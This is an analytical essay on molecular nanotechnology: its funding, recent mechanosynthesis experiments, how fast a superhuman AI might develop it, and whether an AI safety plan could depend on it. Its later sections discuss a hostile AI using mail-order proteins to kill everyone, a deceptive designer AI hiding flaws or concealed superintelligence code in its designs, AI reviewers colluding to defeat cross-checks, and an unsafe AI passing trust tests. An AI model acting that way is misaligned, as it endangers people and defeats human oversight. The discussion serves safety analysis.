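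### Whether money explains the delay

Proponents reply that nobody ever properly funded the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology: A Policy Primer* puts US federal appropriations for nanotechnology at about $21.8 billion up to the 2016 fiscal year, but little of this went toward Drexler's goal. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The British academies, though unsympathetic to the proponents, also knew of no funding agency that had supported research on assemblers.

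Drexler thinks the lack of agreement about feasibility holds the field back. The problem can become circular, because reviewers won't endorse the idea without experiments, and few funders will pay for those experiments until reviewers endorse it.

Jones told GiveWell that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. His example was Eigler's work, which attracted investment after Eigler moved single atoms. The advances people hoped for did not follow, and the investment declined. Jones also argues that much ordinary nanoscience bears directly on *Nanosystems*, though nobody funded it for that purpose. But he partly agrees with Drexler. He thinks specialization and competition in American science discourage grand projects, and investors' wish for quick returns discourages long ones. He estimated that about £10 million a year for ten years would be enough for progress, though he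 would have spent it on soft machines of the kind found in cells.

The few funded projects give some evidence on each side. Moriarty's group had £1.7 million but could not get clear images of diamond. CBN Nano Technologies, with longer backing and a redesigned microscope, has carried out hundreds of guided reactions. Snodin guessed that the world was spending $10 million to $100 million a year on work fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology, mostly at CBN and at Zyvex, a Texas firm that also works with scanning probes. Funded work has evidently achieved some of what critics doubted, but it is still far from producing a machine.

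Lack of funding probably explains part of the delay, though nobody can say how much. The forecasts that missed their dates were still wrong, because predicting when a technology will arrive includes predicting that somebody will pay for it. The lack of funding also doesn't show that the machines would have worked with more money.

### The reviews after the experiments of 2025–2026

The new mechanosynthesis results have made the British review more outdated than the others. The academies repeated Smalley's argument that an atom would stick to the tool, but the Canadian team's tool released its carbon in more than 90% of first placements on coated silicon. The academies also said that matter at this scale appears incompatible with the technology, which is now hard to defend for single reactions. The experiments have not tested the academies' claims about self-copying robots.

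The National Research Council's conclusion has held up better. The Canadian team has supplied the kind of evidence the committee asked for, with calculations alongside counts of successes and failures. But none of the four things the committee thought unpredictable can yet be predicted for a factory. Three kinds of guided reaction work well on silicon. The longest run of successes is still too short to rule out an error rate of nearly 2%, and the operators make about one attempt a minute. No device runs continuously yet, so nobody can measure energy efficiency.

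Open Philanthropy's statement that there was no focused effort to develop the technology is out of date. Its finding of no consensus is harder to overturn. The people it interviewed disagreed mainly about materials, scale and the route to hard machines, and reactions on a silicon surface at 77 kelvin or below don't settle most of those questions. Snodin called scanning probes a less promising approach, but also the most likely source of a surprise. The Canadian results are a reason to raise his estimate a little, but they don't change his point about how much engineering remains.

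The British academies, the National Research Council's committee and Open Philanthropy all assumed that people would do the research. The committee mentioned AI only as something that nanotechnology might help to develop, and set the subject aside as premature. Open Philanthropy listed the effect of molecular manufacturing on AI as a topic for policy research, but not the reverse. Its interviewees expected attentive observers to see the technology coming, because machines would gradually become stiffer and gain more moving parts. Marblestone added that a secret project would leave visible gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time, and would probably miss lucky discoveries such as DNA origami. These judgements are about how human scientists work, but Snodin treated the arrival of transformative AI as a separate case, partly because he thought it might be hard to make useful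 plans for anything after it.

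## Whether a superhuman AI could develop nanotechnology quickly

Forecasts that don't account for AI place molecular nanotechnology decades or centuries away, mostly because research has moved slowly. Some writers think a superhuman AI would need only weeks or a few years, because they believe the slow part is working out what to build, which a machine could do very quickly. Their critics think the slow part is laboratory work, which even a superhuman AI would have to wait for.

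### The mail-order route

Yudkowsky (2007) set out the best-known fast route in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an AI that suddenly became far more capable than people, and gave it these steps:

1. The AI works out protein folding well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs together.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them. Some already advertised a 72-hour turnaround.
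3. Somebody receives the vials and mixes them as instructed.
4. The proteins assemble into a primitive machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, builds whatever outside signals tell it to build. In one version of the story the signals are sounds.
5. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it reaches molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person would experience that week as roughly 19,000 years. He added that this was only the scheme he could think of, and that an AI with so much time might find a better one.

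This is Drexler's 1981 plan, carried out by a much faster engineer. The first two steps no longer sound far-fetched, since programs now design proteins that bind a chosen target, often within one round of testing, and companies routinely make DNA to order. The fourth step has no working example outside living cells, and the fifth requires the whole transition from soft machines to hard ones. If each delivery takes 72 hours, only two orders fit in a week, so almost everything would have to work the first time.

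In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published longer discussions online to accompany it. One of these, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, gives the engineering argument without the one-week timetable. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but proteins can assemble other materials, as they do in bone and wood. An AI could therefore use proteins as its first tools and build smaller, more precise tools from stronger materials. MIRI also repeats Drexler's point that evolution can miss designs that engineers could reach.

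Bone and wood, like the glass shells of diatoms, are weak precedents because proteins don't put each atom in a designed place. MIRI notes that someone later sketched an arm like Drexler's with 2,596 atoms instead of millions. A smaller arm would take fewer steps to build but would hold its tool less stiffly.

MIRI's best guess is that developing nanotechnology quickly looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and wouldn't require a very long testing phase. MIRI accepts that the first AIs to surpass people might not manage it.

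Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, has similarly predicted that a huge population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into the process of inventing technologies and more powerful successors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes this prediction in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and takes it to mean a year or two after AI research is automated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and lists nanotechnology among the possible dangers.

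### What a computer can work out

Since the 1920s, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules. In principle, an AI could use it to calculate, without running an experiment, what happens when a tool touches a surface, though the calculation would take a great deal of computing power.

Electrons repel one another, so a program cannot solve for each one separately. An exact method has to consider every way of sharing the electrons among the available orbitals, the regions they can occupy. With 20 electrons and 20 orbitals, half the electrons spinning each way, there are

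(20! ÷ (10! × 10!))² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰

arrangements, which a large computer can handle. With 40 electrons and 40 orbitals there are about 1.9 × 10²². Storing one ordinary number for each would take roughly 150 billion terabytes. A small model of a diamond surface has several hundred electrons, so even a vastly larger computer wouldn't make this method practical.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most trusted one for small molecules, coupled cluster, usually gets energies right to within about 0.04 electronvolts (eV), known as chemical accuracy, for molecules with simple electronic structure. The computing it requires grows with the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a molecule ten times larger takes ten million times as much. Coupled cluster is also less reliable when a bond is half broken, the stage that determines whether a molecular tool lets go.

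Density functional theory (DFT) takes much less computation. It works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following every electron. The density determines the energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that covers the subtler ways electrons avoid each other, so chemists choose among approximate formulas. The time a standard calculation takes grows with the cube of the system's size, so a system ten times larger takes a thousand times as long. Calculations on a few hundred atoms are routine.

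Reducing the computation in this way makes the results less accurate. For the energy barriers that control reactions, typical errors range from a little under 0.1 eV with the best common formulas to about 0.4 eV with those that need the least computation. An error of 0.2 eV changes the predicted rate of a reaction at room temperature by a factor of about 2,300. At 77 kelvin, the higher temperature used in the Canadian mechanosynthesis experiments, the same error changes the rate by a factor of about 10¹³.

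Older DFT formulas miss the weak attractions between molecules that don't share a bond. Those attractions matter for bearings and for gripping parts. Chemists now routinely add corrections for them, although the corrections are approximations too. One critic, who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's technology, therefore goes too far in objecting that DFT ignores these attractions.

AI has already changed this work through machine-learned force models, which are neural networks trained on many DFT calculations to predict the forces on atoms directly. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of Meta's partners, said that models trained on such data could run about 10,000 times faster than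 DFT. But the models reproduce DFT's errors and become unreliable for arrangements of atoms unlike any in their training data.

Better formulas may reduce DFT's errors. In 2025, Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown part of the DFT formula. Its predictions of the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms came close to chemical accuracy. Much of its training data came from very accurate calculations, so an AI could improve the formula somewhat without a laboratory. But those calculations exist only for small systems, so nobody can use them to check a large surface full of half-broken bonds.

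### A reaction too close to call

In the Canadian experiments, whether the germanium tool delivers its pair of carbon atoms to bare silicon depends on which bond breaks as the tool pulls away. Blue and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.213 eV for the germanium bond and 5.184 eV for the silicon bond. The gap of 0.029 eV is smaller than chemical accuracy. The company's paper on hydrogen-coated silicon gives a gap about twice as large for the same two kinds of bond, so the two estimates differ by about as much as the smaller gap.

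In both papers, the silicon bond is the weaker one, so the tool should keep its carbon. If only this difference in bond strength mattered, and the atoms reached equilibrium at 4 kelvin, a gap of 0.029 eV would mean the tool left its carbon behind about once in 10³⁶ attempts. It actually did so in more than half of the attempts on bare silicon and more than 90% of those on coated silicon.

The bond energies are a misleading guide because the atoms don't reach equilibrium. The order in which bonds break depends on where each atom is as the two surfaces separate. The loose end of the carbon pair can also form a second bond to the silicon, which the comparison of two bonds leaves out. On bare silicon, a surface silicon atom can come out instead. Each one has three bonds to its neighbours, worth 2.18 to 2.59 eV apiece. Breaking all three at once would take at least 6.5 eV, more than either of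 the tool's bonds could withstand, but they can break one at a time, and each is less than half as strong as the tool's bonds. Blue and colleagues write that the tiny energy difference and the limits of their model "complicate product prediction".

The fuller simulation for coated silicon did reproduce the transfer, but reproducing a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one. Simulations of the older diamond tool have produced conflicting predictions. In 2004 Mann, Peng, Freitas and Merkle found that the germanium version left its carbon on the diamond in only one run out of five, and that the silicon version never did. In later simulations by the same collaboration, the germanium version succeeded reliably. No experiment has shown which result was right.

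Predictions are more reliable when the energies are further apart. The Canadian team calculated that its silicon-removing tool had a bond 0.275 eV stronger, and that tool behaved as expected every time. An AI that knew the limits of its simulations could restrict itself to reactions with wide energy gaps, though this would leave it fewer reactions to build with.

### What the equations leave out

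Even a perfect calculation has to start with the right atoms in the right places. An AI cannot work out from equations alone which impurity has settled on a surface, what shape the end of a microscope tip has taken, or which published result came from a contaminated sample, so somebody has to examine the particular surface, tip or sample. Blue and colleagues could not say for certain what chemical state their tool was in after it had removed a silicon atom. When they took one atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms rearranged into a new pair across the gap.

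In 2023 a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations argued in detail that such laboratory problems would hold an AI back. He had asked Philip Moriarty why the Nottingham group gave up on diamond. Moriarty explained that a tip that loses its shape on silicon can usually recover it there. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it, and move it back. The physicist thought that a theorist without laboratory experience would almost never foresee such a problem.

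He argues that people would slow the AI down whether or not it tried to replace them. If it relied on people to do its experiments, they would order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment at a human pace. To replace them, it would first need a specialized robotic laboratory, which people would also have to build, and he expected this to take more than a few years. The AI could not use nanotechnology to speed up the construction, because it would not have any yet. *Contra EY*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky, also argues that an AI needs people to act in the physical world until it has built machines of its own.

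He guessed that Drexler-style nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. A commenter replied that the rate achieved by human science was beside the point, and asked what a million cooperating superhuman AIs could do in a few years. The two of them then gave estimates, which both described as guesses:

| Claim | The physicist | The commenter |
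|---|---|---|
| A self-copying factory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | 0–10% | about 80% |
| Some self-copying machine more impressive than living cells is possible, in any material | above 95% | about 95% |
| A million superhuman AIs would build something like a nanofactory within a few years | thinks not, but gives no figure | about 50% |
| They would build it from diamondoid | no separate figure | about 5% |

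They disagree about diamond and speed, but hardly about whether better self-copying machines are possible in some material. Yudkowsky now mostly avoids the word "diamondoid" and speaks more generally of machines with strong covalent bonds. The physicist complained that this is too vague to check, since every living cell is full of covalent bonds.

The commenter didn't know how much research is needed, so they spread the probability over many powers of ten and arrived at 50%. Suppose the job needs anywhere from as much research as has been done so far to ten billion times as much, with each power of ten equally likely. AIs that could do 100,000 times as much would then have a 50% chance of finishing. If they could do 100,000 times as much thinking but only 100 times as many experiments, and experiments were the limit, the chance would fall to 20%. The estimate therefore still depends on the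 disputed question of how much laboratory work would limit progress.

Part of the physicist's case is now out of date. He wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but by 2026 the Canadian team had done it hundreds of times on silicon. The team's inverted microscope was a clever idea that removed much of the trial and error, and a superhuman AI might have many such ideas. But it still took a company years of chemistry and instrument-building to make this one work.

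Some of his objections also assumed that the AI was working in secret against people's wishes. An aligned AI could openly ask governments for laboratories and thousands of technicians.

### A billion years to think

In a separate discussion, another commenter imagined a team of 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. The team could use 10³⁰ computer operations but run essentially no useful experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology that works at the first attempt, and argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would be like this team, only more capable.

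The critic who runs the nanotechnology company answered with a flat no, arguing that a billion years of thought won't reveal how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The critic added that a designer without a laboratory cannot tell which published experiments are wrong. Many different models of how molecules behave would fit the literature about equally well, and the designer would have no way to choose between them.

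The comparison to fingers fits an impurity on a surface, whose location can't be worked out from theory, but it fits a chemical reaction poorly. The known equations determine a reaction's outcome, and a patient team could restrict itself to reactions it can calculate well.

The critic calculated that the largest supercomputer would need about 30,000 years to perform 10³⁰ operations. If a DFT calculation of the kind in Open Molecules 2025 takes about 10¹⁶ operations, 10³⁰ operations would be enough for 10¹⁴ calculations. That is enough to screen a vast number of tools, but not to watch for rare failures. A simulation of moving atoms advances by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds with each calculation, so 10¹⁴ calculations cover a tenth of a second, in which one device running at Drexler's speed would carry out 100,000 operations. A learned model 10,000 times faster would reach a billion device operations,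 a million times too few to observe an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

The team would instead have to calculate the energy barrier for each possible failure, and even after a billion years it could not find out whether it had thought of them all.

### Fewer tests, or many at once

In MIRI's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even extremely intelligent minds must sometimes wait for experimental results. They argue that such minds would need fewer tests and would find ways to run them faster.

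One of its examples is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers waited several years for the 1919 eclipse to test it, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker could have accepted it sooner. The example shows that existing data can contain more information than most people notice. It is less useful as a guide to nanotechnology, because Einstein was looking for a law, while chemists already know the laws they need. They lack a way to apply those laws without heavy computation, and they lack knowledge of the particular surfaces and molecules they work with.

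MIRI's comparison of software with space probes is more helpful. Programmers test constantly because a test takes almost no time or money, whereas the builders of a space probe think for years to get everything right before launch. How much people experiment therefore depends partly on how much effort thinking takes. An AI that could think with almost no effort would plan more and test less than any human laboratory, so estimates based on human laboratories probably overstate how much testing it would need.

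Another suggestion is to build a device that works whichever way an uncertain fact turns out. MIRI gives the example of GPS satellites, whose designers allowed for clocks that might or might not need Einstein's correction. That was only one uncertainty. A machine with 30 such uncertainties, all affecting one another, has about a billion (2³⁰) possible situations, and no single design is likely to cope with them all. But if each uncertainty concerns a separate part, an engineer needs only two versions of each part, or 60 parts in total, which could go into a single order. An AI would therefore have good reason to design machines from independent modules, much as a factory that tests small blocks can tolerate more errors than one that builds everything in one go.

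Proteins and DNA are particularly well suited to parallel testing because a laboratory can make thousands of designs at once. MIRI also imagines an AI combining several experiments into one. The AI might order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio so that the AI doesn't have to wait for technicians. Nobody has made a bacterium that an AI can program by radio in this way, so the AI would have to use some of its slow early experiments to develop one.

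Parallel tests help only when one test doesn't depend on the result of another. An engineer can try 10,000 versions of a protein arm this week, but can't test the machine the arm is meant to build until one version works. Even the first stage is hard to run in parallel with scanning microscopes, since each new test site needs another cold, vibration-free instrument in a vacuum. The critic who runs the company added that no laboratory is equipped for the relevant experiments, and that preparing one would take years of chemical synthesis and surface studies.

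### How much faster thinking helps

MIRI illustrates the limit with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

T = T₀ × (s + (1 − s)/k)

where T₀ is the original length of the programme, s is the share of it that nobody can speed up, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose people would need 30 years to develop molecular nanotechnology. Some of that is serial experiment, meaning experiments that have to happen one after another. The rest is thinking, which an AI does a thousand times faster:

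| Serial experiment as a share of the 30 years | Time with the AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 3 years | 10 times |
| 3% | 11 months | 32 times |
| 1% | 4 months | 91 times |

Thinking even faster than this would save almost no time. If a tenth of the programme consists of experiments that must be done one after another, an AI that thinks a million times faster than people would still take three years.

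By this formula, a 30-year programme could fit into Cotra's forecast of one or two years only if serial experiment took up no more than about 3% to 7% of the programme. Fitting a century of progress into five years would require a share below 5%. Yudkowsky's forecast of one week would require the entire programme to contain no more than a week of unavoidable waiting.

Another commenter estimated that AI was unlikely to speed up nanotechnology by more than about ten times, which is the limit if a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence. The commenter gave reasons for this estimate but no calculation. Many experiments need the product of an earlier one, or have to wait for its results because noise makes them hard to predict. Checking whether something worked is slow, since instruments that can image atoms are extremely sensitive to vibration. Early machines would probably need very pure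 ingredients and break down often, so it would take several generations to produce one that was useful for much. The commenter estimated that the work would cost about a billion dollars with human researchers, much of it for experiments done in sequence.

All these figures are based on a fixed share, but an AI would also work on speeding up the experiments. If better simulations removed half of the tests, and robots working day and night made the rest ten times faster, the 15 years in the first row would become nine months. If robots only doubled the speed, it would become nearly four years. MIRI cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after improved methods allowed scientists to map most of the genome in the final two years. This is a good example of people finding a slow step and speeding it up, though the project still took 13 years.

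Some delays are harder to shorten. Bacteria usually need hours to make a useful amount of protein. After a vacuum chamber is opened, it typically needs a day or more of heating and pumping before it is clean enough for work on bare surfaces. An AI could buy more chambers or plan its work to open them less often, but it could not make gas leave the chamber walls much faster.

### Laboratories run by AI

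Automated laboratories give some idea of how much experiments can be sped up. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and took a measurement. The new one keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it continuously. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time by speeding up the experiment itself, not the planning or analysis.

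CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines AI models with robots that mix, heat and test materials. Ju Li's team reported in 2025 that it had tried more than 900 chemical recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst and run 3,500 tests in three months. The best recipe gave more than nine times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt also uses cameras to detect mistakes, such as a misplaced sample, and suggests corrections. This begins to address the kind of mishap that the physicist thought only people would catch. The team still described CRESt as an assistant, and people did most of the debugging.

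In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the AI model GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. Testing thousands of recipes per round is much quicker than testing them one at a time, as MIRI's argument implies. People still had to handle reagents and improve the laboratory procedures.

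These systems all vary recipes within a procedure that already works, on equipment that people built for it. Mechanosynthesis has no standard procedure, and the AI-controlled microscope at Oak Ridge stopped whenever a person had to repair its tip.

Automatic checking can fail too. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, largely because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. If a fast laboratory misidentifies its products, an AI can quickly base many further experiments on false results. Atomic structures on a surface are at least as hard to identify as powders.

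### Counting the rounds

Few people have tried to estimate these numbers, although much depends on them. In July 2026, Epoch AI remarked that writers on the future of AI have thought carefully about how capable AIs might become, but that almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for them to develop. It proposed that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state their assumptions about the number, speed and physical equipment of the AIs, and then estimate how long development would take. The only public example it could think of was Damon Binder's study of how fast an economy with plentiful robot labour could expand its solar power.

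Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind would do. It suggests that researchers could analyze what a billion AIs could do if each only matched the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, the analysis would at least show which extra ability the faster forecasts depend on.

For the protein route, a rough version of the estimate needs two numbers: how many rounds of experiment have to follow one another, and how long a round takes. Three days is the delivery time in Yudkowsky's scenario. Two weeks is closer to what a laboratory usually needs to obtain a gene, produce the protein and test it. Two months might be realistic when chemists have to make an unfamiliar molecule first. If thinking takes no time at all, the totals are:

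| Length of one round | 20 rounds in sequence | 200 rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 weeks | 9 months | nearly 8 years |
| 2 months | 3 years 4 months | 33 years |

Cotra's timeline of one or two years fits some of these combinations, and the critics' longer timelines fit others. Automated laboratories are shortening each round, but the number of rounds needed to build a whole nanofactory is much harder to guess, because nobody has yet used one designed molecular machine to build a better one.

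## Whether a safety plan could depend on nanotechnology

Even if nanofactories are possible and an AI can design one, a group hoping to use them for a pivotal act, the single step that would end the danger from unsafe AI, must meet four other conditions. It must finish before a rival builds an unsafe AI, and it must make the machines with the laboratories, materials and people it can get. The machines must work on or near their first large use, and they must do only what the group intended.

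### Deadlines and second chances

Yudkowsky discusses the deadline in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay, where he expects that two years after one group has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. Elsewhere he mentions deadlines of six months and three years. He argues that an agreement among the most powerful groups would postpone the deadline but not remove it, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving.

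Six months allows 13 consecutive two-week rounds of experiments, and two years allows 52. The group can't spend all of that time on development, because its machines also need time to multiply. If they double once a day, growing from the mass of a bacterium to one kilogram takes seven weeks, which leaves time for only nine of the 13 rounds.

The group can repeat its laboratory trials, but it may get only one attempt at the pivotal act itself. Yudkowsky chose his usual example, burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that train advanced AI), as a mild overestimate of how powerful such an act has to be. MIRI's essay points out that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at it, because other people would notice.

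Small trials are a poor guide to use on such a large scale. Even if a million machines all pass a test, the true failure rate could be about three in a million. Among 10¹⁵ machines, that would mean three billion failures. A machine that stops working does little harm, but one that attacks the wrong target or keeps copying itself could do a great deal.

Yudkowsky would not choose this act himself because he thinks nanomachines searching for chips in an open, complicated environment would be needlessly hard to align. They would have to distinguish an AI chip from the chip in a hospital ventilator. If they made one mistake per million among 100 billion ordinary chips, they would destroy 100,000 of them. They would also have to stay active for years, or rivals could make new chips.

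A group working openly with a government would find it easier to get laboratories and materials than a group working alone. Critics on AI safety forums have asked what a lone group would do once the chips melt, since every government would then regard it as an enemy and try to seize its AI. Government backing would help with this, but it would also bring more people into the decision, which could take time the group does not have.

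### Why a warning needs less than a plan

Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology as a warning. In his scenario, a hostile AI follows the mail-order route, and its microscopic machines spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least this much and might find a more effective method, so the warning doesn't depend on this route.

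A safety plan has to rely on a specific route to its goal. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to some drastic result, each with a 6% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 71%, which is high enough to justify a warning. But a group that has committed its laboratories and the two years it has to one of those routes has only a 6% chance of success.

A safety plan that relies on nanotechnology needs stronger evidence that it would work than a warning about it does. Even a small chance that it would work justifies precautions against a hostile AI using it, just as a 5% chance of collapse justifies closing a bridge. A hostile AI would also have an easier job than the group, because it could ignore side effects and, unless it had rivals, wait until it was confident of success.

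Threat scenarios also depend on whether the AI could survive without people. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that an AI could make humans lose without winning itself. An AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, since people run the power stations and factories it depends on. One forum commenter expects power grids to fail within days of such an attack. Another replies that an AI with a solar panel and two robots could scavenge more of each and slowly rebuild. Nanotechnology matters here because it could free a hostile AI from human supply chains. If developing it takes years of experiments, people have more time to notice and respond.

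A group with an aligned AI could also ask the AI to choose the route that works best. This recovers some of the advantage of having many routes, but the group then has to trust the AI's choice of route as well as its design.

### Checking a design beyond human understanding

People would have trouble checking the AI's work. MIRI's essay argues that any pivotal act people can't already carry out must rely on things the AI has worked out and they haven't, so they can't predict all of its plan's effects. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

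This may be too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anybody can multiply two large prime numbers to confirm a factorization they could never have found. Parts of a nanofactory might also be easier to check than to design. Engineers could run their own quantum calculations on a bearing, or build it and measure its friction.

It is much harder to confirm that a whole machine does nothing else. Suppose a machine is designed to change its behaviour when it receives one particular 64-bit signal. Engineers testing a million signals a second might need 585,000 years to find it. They would do better to look for the mechanism that responds to the signal, but they would need to understand the design to recognise it.

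Flaws in a design are harder to find if the designer is deceptive. Spot checks find some of an honest designer's mistakes because those could be anywhere, but a deceptive designer would put the flaw where nobody looks. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical AI that hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design for a nanosystem.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to showing an air conditioner design to people in the thirteenth century. They could follow the drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics. The comparison is weak for a sealed factory, since chemists know the laws that govern its parts. It fits better once the products leave the factory and affect ecosystems, economies or human minds, and Yudkowsky applies it to minds.

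The group therefore has to trust the AI itself, based on evidence from safer work. Nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethally dangerous things and correcting it afterwards, and running a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would also cost too much. Whatever makes the AI behave well on small tasks has to carry over to a task unlike any in its training. Developers still struggle with this on far simpler work. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

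### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky uses a test task to describe the kind of AI that such a plan needs. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cell but not down to the molecule, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a fruit cell by cell, so an AI that succeeds must be very capable. Making the strawberries as asked would show that people can direct it, and stopping afterward would show that it accepts limits on what it does.

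One critic objects that a benevolent AI could fail the test by refusing to stop, since nearly two people die every second while it stands idle. Another critic finds "nothing else" too vague, because the AI has to get its atoms, power and equipment from somewhere. A defender of the task suggests putting all the resources in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and requiring the AI not to affect the wider world directly. Restraint is the right thing to test for a plan based on nanotechnology, because the group wants the AI to carry out one act and then stop.

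People also disagree about whether the task needs nanotechnology. One commenter sketched a way to do it with ordinary biology: start with genetically identical ovules, strip the genome to the minimum, grow the fruit without a plant in a tightly controlled chamber, and steer the cells with light. The commenter guessed that this would take 1,000 people a century. Another doubted it could work, because tiny random differences would grow unless something inside the fruit corrected them.

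If the guess is right, the work would take 100,000 person-years. A million AIs working at human speed could finish it in about five weeks if it were all thinking and could be divided evenly among them. But the commenter expected most of the work to consist of small practical discoveries, so the AIs would spend much of their time waiting for the next discovery to become possible.

An unsafe AI could still pass the test, because it might want people to trust it with something bigger. An AI able to do the task might also be able to build dangerous machines, so the test could be what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, an attempt in which failure kills everyone and there is no second try.

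### Tests in stages, and devices with limits

A group can get some evidence at lower risk by building up gradually. A commenter quoted in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, a forum page, would use an AI built for narrow tasks and withhold enough information about the physical world and human biology to keep it from planning a takeover. People would then use only the solutions they could verify or test. Such testing fits the protein route fairly well, since engineers could test a designed hinge before building the arm that uses it. Withholding facts about the physical world is harder when the AI has to design machines that work in it.

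Staged tests are good at finding engineering mistakes, but they are less useful against an AI that behaves well until the last stage. They also take time. Ten stages, each with two weeks of independent review, would use 20 of the 26 weeks before a six-month deadline.

Designers can also build machines that lack the means to do much harm, such as Merkle's signal-driven assembler and the single-purpose devices of a factory. Checking that a device has no memory or power supply of its own is easier than predicting everything a complicated device might do.

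But a pivotal act has to affect the world outside the factory. Machines that searched for chips would need their own sensors, energy and instructions, so they would lose most of these safeguards. The group could keep the safeguards by choosing an act that needs only the products of a sealed factory, such as large amounts of ordinary equipment. Yudkowsky says the act he would choose is simpler than destroying every GPU, but he deliberately doesn't name it, so nobody else can judge how much it would require of the AI.

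### Drexler's division of the work

Drexler does not want to rely on one trusted AI. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides a large project into four jobs:

- Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticize them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems.
- Specialized AI systems carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
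- Other AI systems monitor the results and report to people, who can change the plan.

He thinks this could be safe even if none of the systems is trustworthy, as long as they don't collude. To prevent collusion, he would use many different systems with opposed goals and limit how they communicate. Each would get only the information its job requires and would answer each question without memory of earlier ones. He would also arrange the work so that one dissenting system could expose a deception.

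One AI system might design a pump for a nanofactory while ten others are rewarded for finding flaws in it. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching a hidden flaw, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand. But reviewers trained on much the same text may have the same blind spots. If there is a 5% chance that none of them can see the flaw, adding more reviewers like them can't reduce the chance of missing it below 5%.

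False alarms would also be a problem. If each of the ten reviewers rejected 10% of sound designs, only 35% of sound designs would pass all ten reviews. People would then have to settle technical disputes between machines that understand the subject much better than they do.

Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent systems would collude anyway. In MIRI's example, one AI designs a nanosystem and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks the design secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that lets the design through. The checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, so the two have a deal without discussing it. People can't take part in such deals because they can't reason reliably about the code of either system.

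Drexler replies that his critics are claiming collusion is inevitable, so he only has to show that some arrangements would prevent it. This is a fair answer, but a group relying on his proposal would need a particular arrangement and good evidence that it works. Tests on weaker systems might not provide that evidence, because the bargain Yudkowsky describes depends on abilities those systems lack.

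Yudkowsky would prefer a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it. If it began to think about human or artificial minds, an alarm would go off and people would shut the project down. He prefers this to having AIs police each other because those AIs would have to think about deception, which he would rather keep out of the system. He still expects his version to fail, but thinks it is more likely to work.

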